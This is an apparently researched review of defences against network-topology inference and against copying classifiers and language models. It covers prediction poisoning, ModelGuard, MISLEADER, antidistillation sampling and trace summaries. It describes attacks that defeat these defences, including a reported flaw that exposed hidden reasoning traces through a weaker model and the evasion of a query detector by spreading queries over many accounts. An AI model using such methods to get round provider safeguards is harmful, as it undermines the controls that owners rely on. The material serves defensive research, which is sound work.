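If F produced an exact match, the proof would nearly be enough. The readings would be A_fake μ, which reveals the real link delays but not how the links are arranged, provided that the delays give no clue to the layout. In general, the limit on added delay prevents an exact match. Each released reading lies between the true reading and the true reading plus the limit, so an attacker who knows the limit can work out a range that contains the true reading.

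In the three-receiver network, where the readings differ by 3 ms, a limit below 3 ms would give no protection, because the attacker would still pair receivers 1 and 2 whatever fake tree ProTO used. By default, ProTO sets the limit to the largest value seen on each path in normal measurements, which may not be large enough for a particular network.

Changing the fake tree can leak more about the real one. ProTO keeps each fake tree for a certain time, so that an attacker who repeats the measurements gets the same answer. Suppose it later replaces the first fake tree in the table with the second. The attacker gets 5, 5 and 2 the first time and 5, 2 and 5 the second. If ProTO can only raise readings, the smaller value for each pair is closer to the truth. Taking the smaller values gives 5, 2 and 2, which are the true readings, so the attacker can recover the real tree even though each fake tree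 is independent of it.

Even if the match were exact, the fake tree would reveal how many internal links the real logical tree has, because the fake matrix has as many columns as the true one.

A valid proof would have to cover the released readings. These readings are independent of the true tree only if the owner is equally likely to release them for every tree the outsider considers possible, as with the readings of 5, 5 and 5 in the earlier example. To achieve this, the owner must add enough delay to hide the differences between those trees, and choosing a fake tree at random does not reduce the amount needed.

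### AntiTomo and RoTO

Later systems changed how the owner chooses the false delays. AntiTomo (2022) builds on ProTO and, according to Du and colleagues, also keeps the false delays as close as possible to the real ones, to make the defence harder to notice. But false delays that are closer to the real ones also reveal more about them, so the gap in ProTO's proof matters more.

Du and colleagues criticise the earlier systems for assuming that the owner can control every probe's delay precisely and knows which inference method the attacker uses. Their system, RoTO, trains a neural network that turns the true tree into a false shared-path delay for each pair of receivers. During training, they add random positive noise to stand in for congestion and detection errors, and a simulated attacker considers up to 50 candidate trees. The training rewards a large average difference between the attacker's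 tree and the true one and penalises large changes to the delays.

Hou and colleagues had considered maximising this difference but rejected the idea, because an attacker who knew the owner's aim could look for the trees that differ most from the inferred one and expect the real tree to be among them. Choosing the fake tree at random avoids this problem.

The experiments used Gabriel, a synthetic network with 25 nodes and 40 links, and Germany50, which is based on a real network and has 50 nodes and 88 links. The paper calls Gabriel a tree, but a tree with 25 nodes has only 24 links, so the researchers presumably used the tree of routes from one source. The attackers used rooted neighbour-joining, maximum likelihood, and two neural networks trained to infer layouts from delays, NeuTomography and DeepNT.

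The table shows the similarity between the attacker's inferred tree and the true tree on Gabriel, computed with the same formula as in the ProTO tests. Lower scores mean the attacker's tree was further from the true one. ChameleonNet designs its fake trees to hide chosen critical nodes.

| Defence | Rooted neighbour-joining | Maximum likelihood | NeuTomography | DeepNT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProTO | 0.652 | 0.662 | 0.718 | 0.654 |
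| SecureNT | 0.653 | 0.651 | 0.683 | 0.650 |
| AntiTomo | 0.648 | 0.658 | 0.671 | 0.652 |
| ChameleonNet | 0.633 | 0.648 | 0.677 | 0.623 |
| RoTO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.653 | 0.621 |

RoTO has the lowest score in every column, and it also scored lowest against all four methods on Germany50. Its advantage seems to come from training against the simulated attacker. Without that training, its average similarity in a test on Gabriel rose from 0.627 to 0.661, about the same as AntiTomo's average in the table.

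RoTO was also less affected by imprecise control over delays. When the attacker used rooted neighbour-joining, the share of links they got wrong fell from about 0.39 to 0.35 under RoTO as the noise increased, and from 0.29 to 0.20 under ProTO.

### How much the differences mean

The scores varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 0.045 to 0.073. Against rooted neighbour-joining, RoTO's average was 0.029 lower than AntiTomo's, about half a standard deviation. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a run with RoTO would mislead the attacker more than a run with AntiTomo about 65% of the time, and AntiTomo would outperform ProTO 52% of the time.

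A small gap between averages can still reflect a real difference. About 30 runs of each system would be enough to distinguish RoTO from AntiTomo at the 5% significance level, but distinguishing AntiTomo from ProTO would take about 1,500 of each. Du and colleagues don't report how many runs they made.

They also give no score for a random tree or an undefended network. Without a score for an undefended network, readers can't tell how much each defence lowered the similarity. If random trees score about 0.6 on Gabriel, as they did on the networks in the ProTO tests, all five defences already make rooted neighbour-joining perform almost as badly as a random guess. RoTO would then have little room to improve on the others, because a tree that reliably scores worse than a random guess also gives away information about the real one.

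The paper's measure of wrong links is less reassuring. It is the share of all links in the true and inferred trees that appear in only one of them. With RoTO on Gabriel, rooted neighbour-joining scored 0.377, so the two trees shared 62% of their combined links. With ProTO, they shared 74%. This much overlap may be enough for a flooding attack, but it is unclear how much of it is due to chance, because this measure has no random baseline either.

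The abstract makes the gains look larger. It reports an average improvement of 34% in structural similarity, a score based on the numbers of nodes and links, connections per node, and the network's diameter. Against rooted neighbour-joining on Gabriel, that score fell from 0.743 with ProTO to 0.718 with RoTO, an improvement of 3.4%, so the 34% probably has a misplaced decimal point. The abstract also reports a 42.6% improvement in wrong links, which matches the same comparison with ProTO, but the improvement over ChameleonNet was about 10%.

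Scores from different papers can't be ranked together. ProTO reduced similarity to about 0.6 in its designers' tests, but only to between 0.65 and 0.72 in the RoTO tests. Both sets of tests used the same similarity formula, but the networks, link delays and some of the inference methods differed. Rankings can change even within one paper. Against rooted neighbour-joining, ChameleonNet did better than AntiTomo on Gabriel but worse on Germany50. Kim and colleagues had to write their own versions of NetHide and the other systems they compared because the original code was not public, so such results also depend on how closely those versions match the originals.

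Overheads are no easier to compare, because Du and colleagues convert added delay into a concealment score between 0 and 1, while ProTO's overheads are increases of 1.3% and 2.0%.

### Attackers who know the defence

The choice of attacker can matter more than any of these differences. In the simulations by Meier and colleagues, attackers chose their targets from NetHide's false map, and enough obfuscation kept their success rate below 1%. *You Can Obfuscate, but You Cannot Hide* (Huang, Xue and colleagues, 2024) tested attackers who accounted for how NetHide and EqualNet work. These attackers succeeded 80–95% of the time, with an overhead of only 10–20%.

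They did not test systems that alter delays, such as ProTO and RoTO. Du and colleagues call the two neural-network attackers in their own experiments adaptive, but they trained these attackers to tolerate random noise, not to recognise RoTO's changes. A fully informed attacker could run RoTO on many invented trees and train an inference method on the results. Once trained, RoTO's neural network always produces the same false delays for the same tree, so its weights are the only secret apart from noise in the computer network.

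## Perturbing a classifier's predictions against copying

A false network map misleads an attacker who trusts the measurements. Most defences against copying a classifier rely on the attacker making the same mistake. The owner changes the classifier's output probabilities so that a model trained on them performs poorly. This protects against functional extraction, so the defence succeeds if the copy is inaccurate, whether or not the original's weights stay hidden.

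### How a substitute learns from probabilities

In distillation, the substitute learns to reproduce the probabilities that the owner's model returns. For an input x, write y for the returned probabilities and f(x) for the substitute's own. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss,

−Σ yₖ log f(x)ₖ

which is smallest when f(x) equals y. At each step, the training program works out which small change to the weights would lower the loss fastest, and moves the weights that way. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Prediction Poisoning*, write this update as

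u = Gᵀy

G has a row for each class and a column for each weight. Each entry is the rate at which the logarithm of the substitute's probability for that class rises with that weight. The update is therefore an average of the rows of G, weighted by the returned probabilities. The owner controls y but can't change G.

For the photograph in the opening section, the classifier returns probabilities of 0.67 for cat, 0.24 for dog and 0.09 for fox. If the untrained substitute gives each class one third, and training adjusts its three logits directly, the update is the returned probabilities minus the substitute's own, which is +0.34 for cat, −0.09 for dog and −0.24 for fox.

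The owner wants a replacement answer ŷ that spoils this update. Its probabilities must be non-negative and add up to one. Most defences also set a budget ε, which is the maximum sum of the absolute changes to the probabilities. Moving 0.2 from one class to another uses 0.4 of this budget, because the change counts in both classes. Many defences also require the most likely class to stay the same.

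### Rounding and label-only answers

The oldest defences return less information. Rounding to one decimal place turns the example's probabilities into 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and a label-only service returns just "cat".

Orekondy and colleagues tested the label-only service as the extreme case. With 50,000 queries, removing the probabilities lowered the copy's accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. On CUB200, which covers 200 bird species, accuracy fell by 23.4 points. With that many categories, the probabilities of the wrong answers contain useful information, such as which species look alike.

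### Turning the training step

Prediction poisoning, the defence that Orekondy and colleagues proposed, looks for the answer whose update makes the largest angle with the true one. It maximises

‖ Gᵀŷ/‖Gᵀŷ‖ − Gᵀy/‖Gᵀy‖ ‖²

within the budget. The owner doesn't have the outsider's substitute, so the defence calculates G from a stand-in, and a network with fixed random weights worked best. An exact solution is hard to find, so the researchers use a shortcut. They try putting all the probability on each class in turn, keep the class that gives the largest angle, and mix that extreme answer with the true one until the budget runs out.

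Mazeika, Li and Forsyth (2022), in *How to Steer Your Adversary*, replaced the angle with a simpler objective. Their gradient redirection picks a target direction z and maximises how far the update goes that way:

maximise (Gᵀŷ) · z

Each class now has a fixed value, its row of G multiplied by z. The best answer moves probability to the class with the highest value, taking it first from the class with the lowest value, then from the next lowest if the first runs out. The researchers prove that no other answer within the budget does better.

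In the three-class example, let ε be 0.4 and let z point directly away from the true update. The values are then −0.34 for cat, 0.09 for dog and 0.24 for fox, so gradient redirection moves 0.2 from cat to fox. Prediction poisoning also moves probability to fox, but takes it from cat and dog in proportion to their probabilities. The last two columns show how far the update turns and how much of its progress in the true direction remains.

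| Answer | Cat | Dog | Fox | Turn | Progress left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0° | 100% |
| Prediction poisoning | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 32° | 49% |
| Gradient redirection | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 26° | 36% |

The label is "cat" in every row, so a user who reads only the label sees no difference. A substitute trained on either perturbed answer would learn that this cat looks more like a fox than a dog.

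The full version of gradient redirection uses the same z for every query so that changes to different answers don't cancel out. It also trains its stand-in on the outsider's queries, and the experiments assume the owner has all of them before answering any.

Mazeika and colleagues compared the two methods on CIFAR-10 against a copyist with suitable photographs. Without a defence, the substitute misclassified 9.0% of test images. When the owner gave up one percentage point of accuracy, the substitute's error rose to 12.6% with prediction poisoning and 16.4% with gradient redirection. But when the answers could change by only 0.1 on average, gradient redirection raised the error to 9.5%.

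### False answers for unusual inputs

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, tried to spare ordinary users. They assumed that a copyist lacks data like the owner's and has to send unusual inputs. A detector scores how unusual each input is, and the service blends the true answer with a false one from a second network, using more of the false answer for stranger inputs. The second network learns to be wrong by minimising

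−log(1 − f′(x)ᵧ)

where f′(x)ᵧ is the probability it gives to the correct class. This defence can change labels as well as probabilities.

Detectors make mistakes, and a stricter one affects more ordinary users. In tests reported in *Black-Box Dissector* (2021), tightening the detector lowered the accuracy of the owner's model on CIFAR-10 from 91.6% to 85.1%. The defence is also weaker when the copyist has suitable photographs. In the comparison by Mazeika and colleagues, it raised the substitute's error only from 9.0% to 10.4% for the same one-point loss.

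### Undoing the perturbation

An outsider who knows about a defence can reverse some perturbations exactly before training on the answers, just as they could subtract the 1 ms added to every shared-path delay. They can reverse a noise transition matrix, a table that sets how much of each class's probability moves to every other class, if it is invertible and the same for every answer. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes the version by Wu and colleagues (2024) as lightweight structured noise.

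Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *ModelGuard*, made recovery part of the problem. Write Y for the true answers, Ŷ for the released ones and r for whatever method the outsider uses to reconstruct Y. The owner then wants to maximise the loss

L(r(Ŷ), Y)

while keeping every label, staying within the budget ε and releasing valid probabilities. The researchers also prove that, for a substitute with the same architecture, a larger loss forces its weights further from the original's. That is weak evidence of hidden structure, because renumbering the neurons also moves the weights.

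If we measure the outsider's error by squared distance, the best r is the average of the consistent set, meaning all the true answers that could have led to the released one, weighted by how likely each is. Tang and colleagues call this the Bayes attack. The outsider runs the defence on many possible answers, stores the results in a lookup table, finds the entries that match the released answer and averages the originals.

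The owner doesn't know r, so the researchers built two versions of the defence on opposite assumptions. ModelGuard-W assumes that the outsider uses the answers more or less as given. It minimises

Σ ŷₖ log yₖ

which shifts probability towards the classes that the true model considers least likely. With a budget of 0.4, it changes the example to 0.47, 0.24 and 0.29, the same answer as gradient redirection.

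ModelGuard-S assumes the best possible recovery. It aims to maximise the conditional entropy h(Y | Ŷ), the uncertainty about the true answers that remains after the outsider sees the released ones. For N answers with C classes each, Tang and colleagues prove that

expected squared recovery error ≥ (NC/2πe) × exp(2h(Y | Ŷ)/NC)

In practice, ModelGuard-S gives many similar answers the same replacement. It keeps a list of past answers for each label, which starts empty, and handles a new query as follows:

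1. It computes the true answer and searches the list for that label from the top.
2. If any entry is within ε of the true answer, it releases the first such entry.
3. Otherwise it releases the true answer and adds it to the end of the list.

Suppose that ε is 0.4 and the list for "cat" holds one entry, with probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A new photograph with probabilities of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15 differs from that entry by 0.14 in total, so the classifier returns the existing entry. For a photograph with probabilities of 0.45, 0.15 and 0.40, the total difference is 0.62, so the classifier returns the true probabilities and adds them to the list as the second entry.

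If the defense releases the first match rather than the nearest, a repeated query gets the same answer even as the list grows. When the researchers tried releasing the nearest match, 2,335 of 50,000 repeated queries got a different answer on Caltech256, a set of photographs in about 250 categories. Averaging the two answers cut the recovery error for those queries from 0.300 to 0.193.

The entropy bound has a gap because step 3 releases some answers unchanged. An outsider who is the only customer knows that any answer appearing for the first time is true. A continuous quantity that someone knows exactly has an entropy of minus infinity, so one such answer lowers the bound for the whole batch to zero. The argument can still work for answers that reuse an entry if it leaves out one probability per answer, since the other probabilities determine it.

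### How the defences fared against recovery

Tang and colleagues gave the copyist 50,000 general photographs and the same architecture as the owner's model. The defences could change each answer by up to 1.0 in total, although label-only answers and adaptive misinformation exceeded that limit. The table shows the accuracy of the copyist's substitute model on CUB200, where the owner's model scored 82.2%. The recovery network, D-DAE, learns to reverse a defence from examples that the copyist makes with their own small models. The last column gives the highest score among all the attacks, including several not shown.

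| Defence | Answers as given | Labels only | Recovery network | Lookup table | Best attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 49.1% | 71.3% | 71.3% | 71.3% |
| Rounding | 63.3% | 49.1% | 46.1% | 66.3% | 66.3% |
| Label-only service | 49.1% | 49.1% | 48.9% | 33.8% | 53.3% |
| Adaptive misinformation | 52.1% | 27.3% | 39.1% | 71.6% | 71.6% |
| Prediction poisoning | 49.9% | 49.1% | 60.9% | 71.2% | 71.2% |
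| ModelGuard-W | 32.1% | 49.1% | 23.1% | 67.7% | 67.7% |
| ModelGuard-S | 53.0% | 49.1% | 45.5% | 55.6% | 55.6% |

Prediction poisoning lowered a naive copyist's score by 21 points, but the recovery network restored half of that loss and the lookup table restored all of it. ModelGuard-W was the most effective defense against a naive copyist, but that copyist could have scored 17 points higher by ignoring the probabilities and using only the labels. Only ModelGuard-S and the label-only service remained effective against every attack.

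The lookup table probably makes the older defences look weaker than they are. A table of all possible answers would be far too large, so Tang and colleagues filled theirs with answers close to the true ones, which a real outsider doesn't have. This matters most for adaptive misinformation, against which the best attack that didn't use the table scored 52.1%, slightly less than the best of the same attacks scored against ModelGuard-S. For prediction poisoning, the recovery network's 60.9% is enough to show a real weakness.

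The best attacks on the other three datasets follow the same pattern, with smaller differences where there are fewer categories.

| Defence | Caltech256 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 66.0% | 87.9% |
| Rounding | 81.8% | 64.8% | 87.4% |
| Adaptive misinformation | 82.8% | 65.6% | 87.1% |
| Prediction poisoning | 82.8% | 65.3% | 87.2% |
| ModelGuard-W | 80.8% | 62.5% | 85.6% |
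| ModelGuard-S | 75.2% | 59.7% | 85.4% |
| Label-only service | 75.8% | 61.2% | 86.2% |

ModelGuard-S can't protect a model better than the label-only service does, although its results here appear better. It never changes a label, so an attacker can ignore its probabilities and run the most effective label-only attack, which sends several altered copies of each photograph and averages the labels. That attack would score the same 75.8%, 61.2% and 86.2% against ModelGuard-S. A defence that leaves every label unchanged can at most make the probabilities useless to an attacker, and ModelGuard-S comes close to that while still giving users approximate probabilities.

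### Noise that depends on the other queries

Wang and colleagues propose measuring attacks and defences by cost in their Model Privacy framework. The strength of an attack is the cost of building a model from real-world data divided by the cost of building an equally good one from the owner's answers, in the limit as the permitted error shrinks to zero. The strength of a defence is the inverse ratio. They call an attack or defence potent if its strength is infinite.

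Suppose the owner's model is a straight line. Real-world data is noisy, so the squared error of a line fitted to n data points shrinks like 1/n, and halving the permitted error doubles the data needed. The owner's unperturbed answers contain no noise, so a few of them determine the line exactly, however small the permitted error. The attack's strength is therefore infinite, and the owner has good reason to use a defence.

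The framework compares defences at the same utility loss U, the average squared change to an answer. It measures each defence by the error it guarantees in the substitute, for the hardest function in some family and the best learner in some class. Wang and colleagues call this error the privacy level.

The defences differ most when the outsider fits a polynomial. Independent noise typically leaves the substitute with a squared error proportional to U/n, and a constant error leaves it with about U. Wang and colleagues' Order Disguise pushes the error above U by making the outsider choose too high a degree. It combines two patterns of errors, one that leads to the false degree and another that makes the resulting polynomial predict badly. For normally distributed inputs, the substitute's error is then at least proportional to (log n)² × U, so more queries make the substitute worse relative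 to the harm done to users.

In a simulation with a quadratic function and U = 0.25, Order Disguise was the only one of five options that made the substitute's error larger than the error in the answers.

The proofs cover nearest-neighbour averaging and polynomials of one variable, with kernel ridge regression and neural networks in a supplement. When the outsider's learning method is unknown, Wang and colleagues analyse only independent and correlated noise, and they assume that the owner's function is smooth. They also assume that the outsider and ordinary users draw their queries from the same distribution. All the main theorems concern numerical predictions, so the evidence on classifiers comes from experiments.

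That experiment used a model that detects toxic comments, trained on about 160,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Without a defence, 1,000 queries were enough to build a substitute with 85% accuracy. At one cent per query, that costs $10, while having people label the original training data costs more than $1,000. Randomly shuffling some of the probabilities did little to prevent copying. Adaptive misinformation also did little, especially when the queries came from the same source as the training data.

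The researchers' own method, Misleading Shift, finds the most common class among the queries and adds a constant to its log-probability in every answer. If most comments are normal and the constant is 1, the method lowers a comment's toxicity score from 60% to 36% before releasing it. The substitutes ended up classifying nearly every comment as normal.

But the attacker in this test trained on the answers as given. An attacker who knew the constant could divide the odds of "normal" by e and recover the 60%, and one who didn't could estimate the constant from a few comments of known toxicity. The shift also changes some labels, as it did here, so ordinary users get some wrong answers.

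### MISLEADER

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *MISLEADER*, dropped the assumption that a copyist's queries look unusual. Large models train on broad public data, so a copyist may have much the same data as the owner. Their defence doesn't try to identify suspicious queries. It replaces the owner's model with a stand-in d that is trained to be hard to copy:

min over d, max over s: E[L(t(x), d(x))] − λ E[L(s(x̃), d(x̃))]

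Here t is the original model, s is a simulated substitute, x is an ordinary training image, and x̃ is a cropped, rotated or recoloured one. The first term keeps the stand-in close to the original. The second rewards it for being far from the substitute, which is trained to match the stand-in as closely as possible. Training alternates between updating the substitute and updating the stand-in. MISLEADER trains stand-ins with three different architectures and releases the average of their predictions.

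The table shows a substitute's accuracy in the main experiments. The copyist had no photographs and used a program to generate artificial inputs. The attack method for probabilities differed from the one for labels.

| Dataset | Copyist uses | No defence | Gradient redirection | MISLEADER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Probabilities | 87.4% | 79.3% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Labels | 84.7% | 84.3% | 71.0% |
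| CIFAR-100 | Probabilities | 58.7% | 39.1% | 15.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Labels | 72.6% | 71.9% | 55.8% |

The large drops are in the rows for probabilities, but anyone who receives probabilities can read off the label. A sensible copyist would therefore use the label attack and reach 71.0% or 55.8%. That is still about 16 points lower than the best attack on an undefended model. On CIFAR-100, two earlier defences limited the label attack to 53.0% and 55.4%, slightly better than MISLEADER.

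The owner loses no accuracy by using the stand-in. It scored 95.5% on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.9% for the original, and 78.2% on CIFAR-100, compared with 76.7%. Both scored 98.9% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Averaging several models often improves accuracy, which would explain the gains.

These high scores also limit what the defence can achieve. A copyist with ordinary photographs would receive labels that are about 95% correct on CIFAR-10, so the artificial queries in the main experiments probably make MISLEADER look stronger than it would be against such a copyist. Cheng and colleagues also tested an attack with natural images and report gains of more than five points over other defences in many cases. They did not test attackers who adapt to the defence, which they leave for future work.

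They also offer a theorem that limits how much a substitute's error can differ between artificial queries and real inputs. The limit grows as the two kinds of input become less alike. The researchers take this as support for making them less alike, but raising an upper limit on an error doesn't force the error to rise.

### Attackers who keep only the label

*ADS-C* (Ullah and Khojasteh, 2026) adapts a defence for language models to classifiers. For each class, a small hidden model estimates how much it would harm a substitute to assign that class a slightly higher probability. ADS-C multiplies this estimate by a strength λ and adds the result to the logarithm of the class's probability. It then lowers λ for each input until the top class keeps a lead of at least 0.05. If the original lead was already smaller than that, it adds nothing.

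In the cat example, the logits are 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for fox. If the estimates are 0, 1 and 4, fox's logit gains on cat's fastest as λ grows, so λ can be at most (2 − 0.05)/4, or about 0.49. At that value, the released probabilities are 0.39 for cat, 0.23 for dog and 0.37 for fox, which leaves cat barely ahead.

The defence never changes the owner's labels, but it cut the accuracy of substitutes trained on the probabilities from 81.4% to 51.8% on CIFAR-10, from 47.3% to 30.0% on CIFAR-100, and from 47.8% to 34.5% on Tiny-ImageNet (200 categories). Substitutes trained only on the labels scored 81.6% on CIFAR-10 and 47.0% on CIFAR-100, almost the same as with no defence. The owner's models were so confident that their probabilities contained little information beyond the label. On CIFAR-10, the median probability of the top class was above 0.99999.

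Hurting a label-only copyist requires giving wrong labels. Ullah and Khojasteh tried this by lifting the protection of the top label on 10% of the inputs. On CIFAR-100, the owner's accuracy fell by 6.4 points and the label-only substitute's by 8.5, or about 1.3 points for each point the owner gave up. With more wrong labels, the ratio fell to 0.8, which is worse for the owner than for the copyist. *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (2025) found that extraction from labels alone still worked when the owner flipped 10% of them. (Graph neural networks classify the members of a network, such as users of a social site, partly by their connections.)

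ADS-C always gives the same answer to the same input, so repeating a query doesn't help an attacker. Ullah and Khojasteh did not test attackers who try to estimate the perturbation and subtract it, the kind of attack that defeated prediction poisoning. *Preventing Model Extraction in Contextual Linear Optimization* (2026) protects systems that predict costs and return the lowest-cost decision. It perturbs decisions in close cases, which made copies less accurate, but it also leaves attackers who model the defence to future work. A few searches found no published attempt to break ModelGuard-S or MISLEADER, though one may exist.

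Owners could perturb more heavily if they knew which customers were copying. *D-ADD* (2025) argues that a defence applied to every query has to stay mild to spare ordinary users, and pairs a detector with random false answers. But detectors that analyse each customer's pattern of queries are easy to evade. In *AI Model Extraction Attacks* (2026), an attacker who spread the queries over 400 accounts reduced the score of one such detector, PRADA, to zero. Splitting the queries wouldn't affect adaptive misinformation, which evaluates each input separately. But it would hinder Order Disguise, which calculates its errors from the outsider's whole batch, and gradient redirection, which trains its stand-in on the outsider's queries.

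## Altering a language model's text against distillation

A classifier's owner can falsify the probabilities while still returning the right label. This is harder with a language model, because the customer reads every token of the answer and a copyist trains on those same tokens. Each token is in effect a label, and copyists who used only the labels did well against most of the defences for classifiers.

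The owner has some freedom to alter the text, because many texts can give the same correct answer. The owner can change the wording, pick a less likely token where several would do, or alter the reasoning that comes before the answer. Many recent models write out this reasoning as intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought. A trace is good training material because it contains the method as well as the result. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists the copying of these traces among the most urgent forms of distillation.

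### Antidistillation sampling

Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, proposed steering a model towards tokens that would harm a student trained on them. (In this literature the owner's model is the teacher and the copy is the student.) A language model normally draws its next token with a probability proportional to exp(log p/τ). Here p is the model's own probability for the token, and τ is the temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common as it rises. Antidistillation sampling adds a term:

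exp(log p/τ + λΔ)

Δ is the harm that training on the token would do to a student, and λ sets the strength of the defence. ADS-C uses the same idea for classifiers, with classes in place of tokens.

Suppose the temperature is 1 and three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, with λΔ values of −0.5, 0 and 1. Their new probabilities are 0.39, 0.32 and 0.29. The third token was rarely chosen before and now comes up almost as often as the second.

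The owner has to estimate Δ without having the student, so a smaller model of the owner's, the proxy, takes its place. The owner also needs a loss ℓ that measures how badly the proxy does at some task, such as a set of maths problems. Write q for the proxy's probability for a token. One small training step on that token moves the proxy's weights in the direction ∇log q, and the loss then rises at the rate

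Δ = ∇ℓ · ∇log q

Calculating this directly would take a separate gradient for every token in the vocabulary, each time the teacher writes a token. But the product is the same in either order, so Δ is also the rate at which log q rises when the proxy's weights move in the direction that makes it worse at the task. That gives a much cheaper procedure:

1. Compute ∇ℓ once, and save a second copy of the proxy whose weights have moved by ε∇ℓ, where ε is very small. This copy is slightly worse at the task.
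2. Before each new token, run both copies and estimate Δ as (log q′ − log q)/ε, where q′ is the worse copy's probability.
3. Add λΔ to the teacher's scaled log-probabilities and draw the token.

The defence therefore favours tokens that a model would give a higher probability if it were worse at maths. Savani and colleagues used an ε of 0.0001, and a λ of 0.00248 for one of their published examples. These values multiply a token's sampling weight by about 2.6 if the worse copy gives it a 4% higher probability.

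The teacher had 7 billion parameters, and the proxy and the student had 3 billion each. The proxy and the student came from different model families (Qwen and Llama), so the defence didn't depend on guessing the student's architecture. The researchers compared antidistillation sampling with raising the temperature, which also makes traces worse for training. Raising the temperature pushed the student's accuracy below its level before distillation only when it cut the teacher's accuracy to 20%. Antidistillation sampling did so with the teacher still at 70%. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) also reports that the student degrades faster than the teacher as λ grows.

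### Right answers in unreadable text

Those percentages are based only on final answers. Savani and colleagues also published some of the traces, which suggest that customers would notice the defence well before the teacher's accuracy fell to 70%.

At 82% accuracy, a trace about a girl saving for a wallet reads normally except for an arithmetic error, corrected immediately, and an unexplained reference to her as "Stingy Betty" in the answer. At 71%, a trace about a painter's sales opens with the word "fiber" over and over and an apology that the model's main role is to provide XML-RPC requests, followed by a correct solution. At 28%, most of the text is fragments in more than one language.

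The usual scoring method can miss flaws in a trace's reasoning. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) follows Savani and colleagues in adding a prompt for the final answer to the end of each trace. Even a trace that strays from the problem can score as correct if the model then produces the right number.

Later defences try to keep the text readable. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) argues that tests should measure how fluent and usable traces are, as well as the teacher's accuracy. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) alters only a few influential parts of a trace, which keeps the rest coherent and makes the change harder for someone copying the model to detect.

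The trace-rewriting researchers edit a trace after the model has finished it. Swapping 30 tokens per trace had little effect, and they suspect that 30 was too few, since another of their methods changed more than 100 on average. Students trained on their rewritten traces scored about 10% on MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test, which is about the same as random guessing.

### Students that keep training

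In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) object that every earlier test of these defences that they know of measured the student straight after distillation, including the test of DOGe ("defensive output generation", 2025). Developers often follow distillation with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training makes its successful attempts more likely.

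Antidistillation sampling, applied at three strengths to a teacher with 1.5 billion parameters, lowered the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% of its original value. A student with 0.5 billion parameters then trained on each set of traces. Immediately after distillation, the students of the altered teachers did worse than the student of the unaltered one. After reinforcement learning, the gap almost disappeared at the two lower strengths. Those students also did better than one that had skipped distillation, so training on the altered traces still helped.

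Only the highest strength did lasting damage, and it also made the teacher useless to customers. Javaheri and colleagues think providers would not accept even a 10% loss.

Their other experiments suggest why the students recover. A student that solves a problem in one attempt out of ten has an accuracy of 10%, but it has an 88% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts, and reinforcement learning can build on that success. In most of the experiments, distillation raised the chance of at least one success in many attempts more than reinforcement learning did. Reinforcement learning improved first-attempt accuracy more, and distillation followed by reinforcement learning gave the best accuracy. Altered traces probably make a student unreliable without removing the useful methods it has picked up.

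This recovery differs from averaging away noise or inverting a perturbation. The copyist doesn't need to know that the owner altered anything, because the answer key to a maths problem provides correct answers that the owner can't change. Relying on an answer key also limits the result, since the damage might last longer where none exists, as in advice or fiction. All the experiments used maths problems, and the students that went through both stages had at most 3 billion parameters.

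### Summaries in place of reasoning

The owner can also withhold the trace and release a summary in its place. Javaheri and colleagues report that the interfaces for GPT, Claude and Gemini do this and return the final answer unchanged. They say the aim is to prevent distillation while still showing customers something of how the model reached its answer. Summaries also reportedly stop models from leaking memorised passwords and access keys.

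Many different traces could produce the same summary, just as many probabilities round to the same value. This makes the original trace hard to recover, but someone copying the model can use any trace that teaches the student equally well.

Javaheri and colleagues tested this first with an open teacher, whose full traces they could use for comparison. They had one model summarise each trace, keeping the steps and key results but not the full derivations. A weak model, which they call an expander, then wrote a new trace from the summary and the final answer. A 3-billion-parameter Llama student trained on these reconstructions did worse at first than one trained on the real traces. After reinforcement learning, the two students performed essentially the same on the two harder test sets.

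They then repeated the experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6, using the summaries that the services return. For comparison, they obtained the hidden traces of the Claude and GPT models through a security flaw. The services send back the full reasoning in encrypted form, and an outsider could pass it to a weaker model from the same family and get that model to output it as plain text. Google had already fixed the flaw in Gemini. After reinforcement learning, students trained on expanded summaries again performed about as well as students trained on the real traces. The tests didn't include the providers' most capable models.

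Releasing still less would hurt customers. A mathematician and a rival developer might both ask for the same proof, and leaving out steps makes it worse for both. Refusing a whole subject can make sense if the subject is dangerous enough. Javaheri and colleagues cite Anthropic's block on cybersecurity questions to Claude Fable 5, which reportedly stopped a rival from copying the model's skills in that field.

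### The campaigns reported in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, accused three Chinese laboratories of copying Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | Among the targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, and grading other models' answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis and computer vision |
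| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

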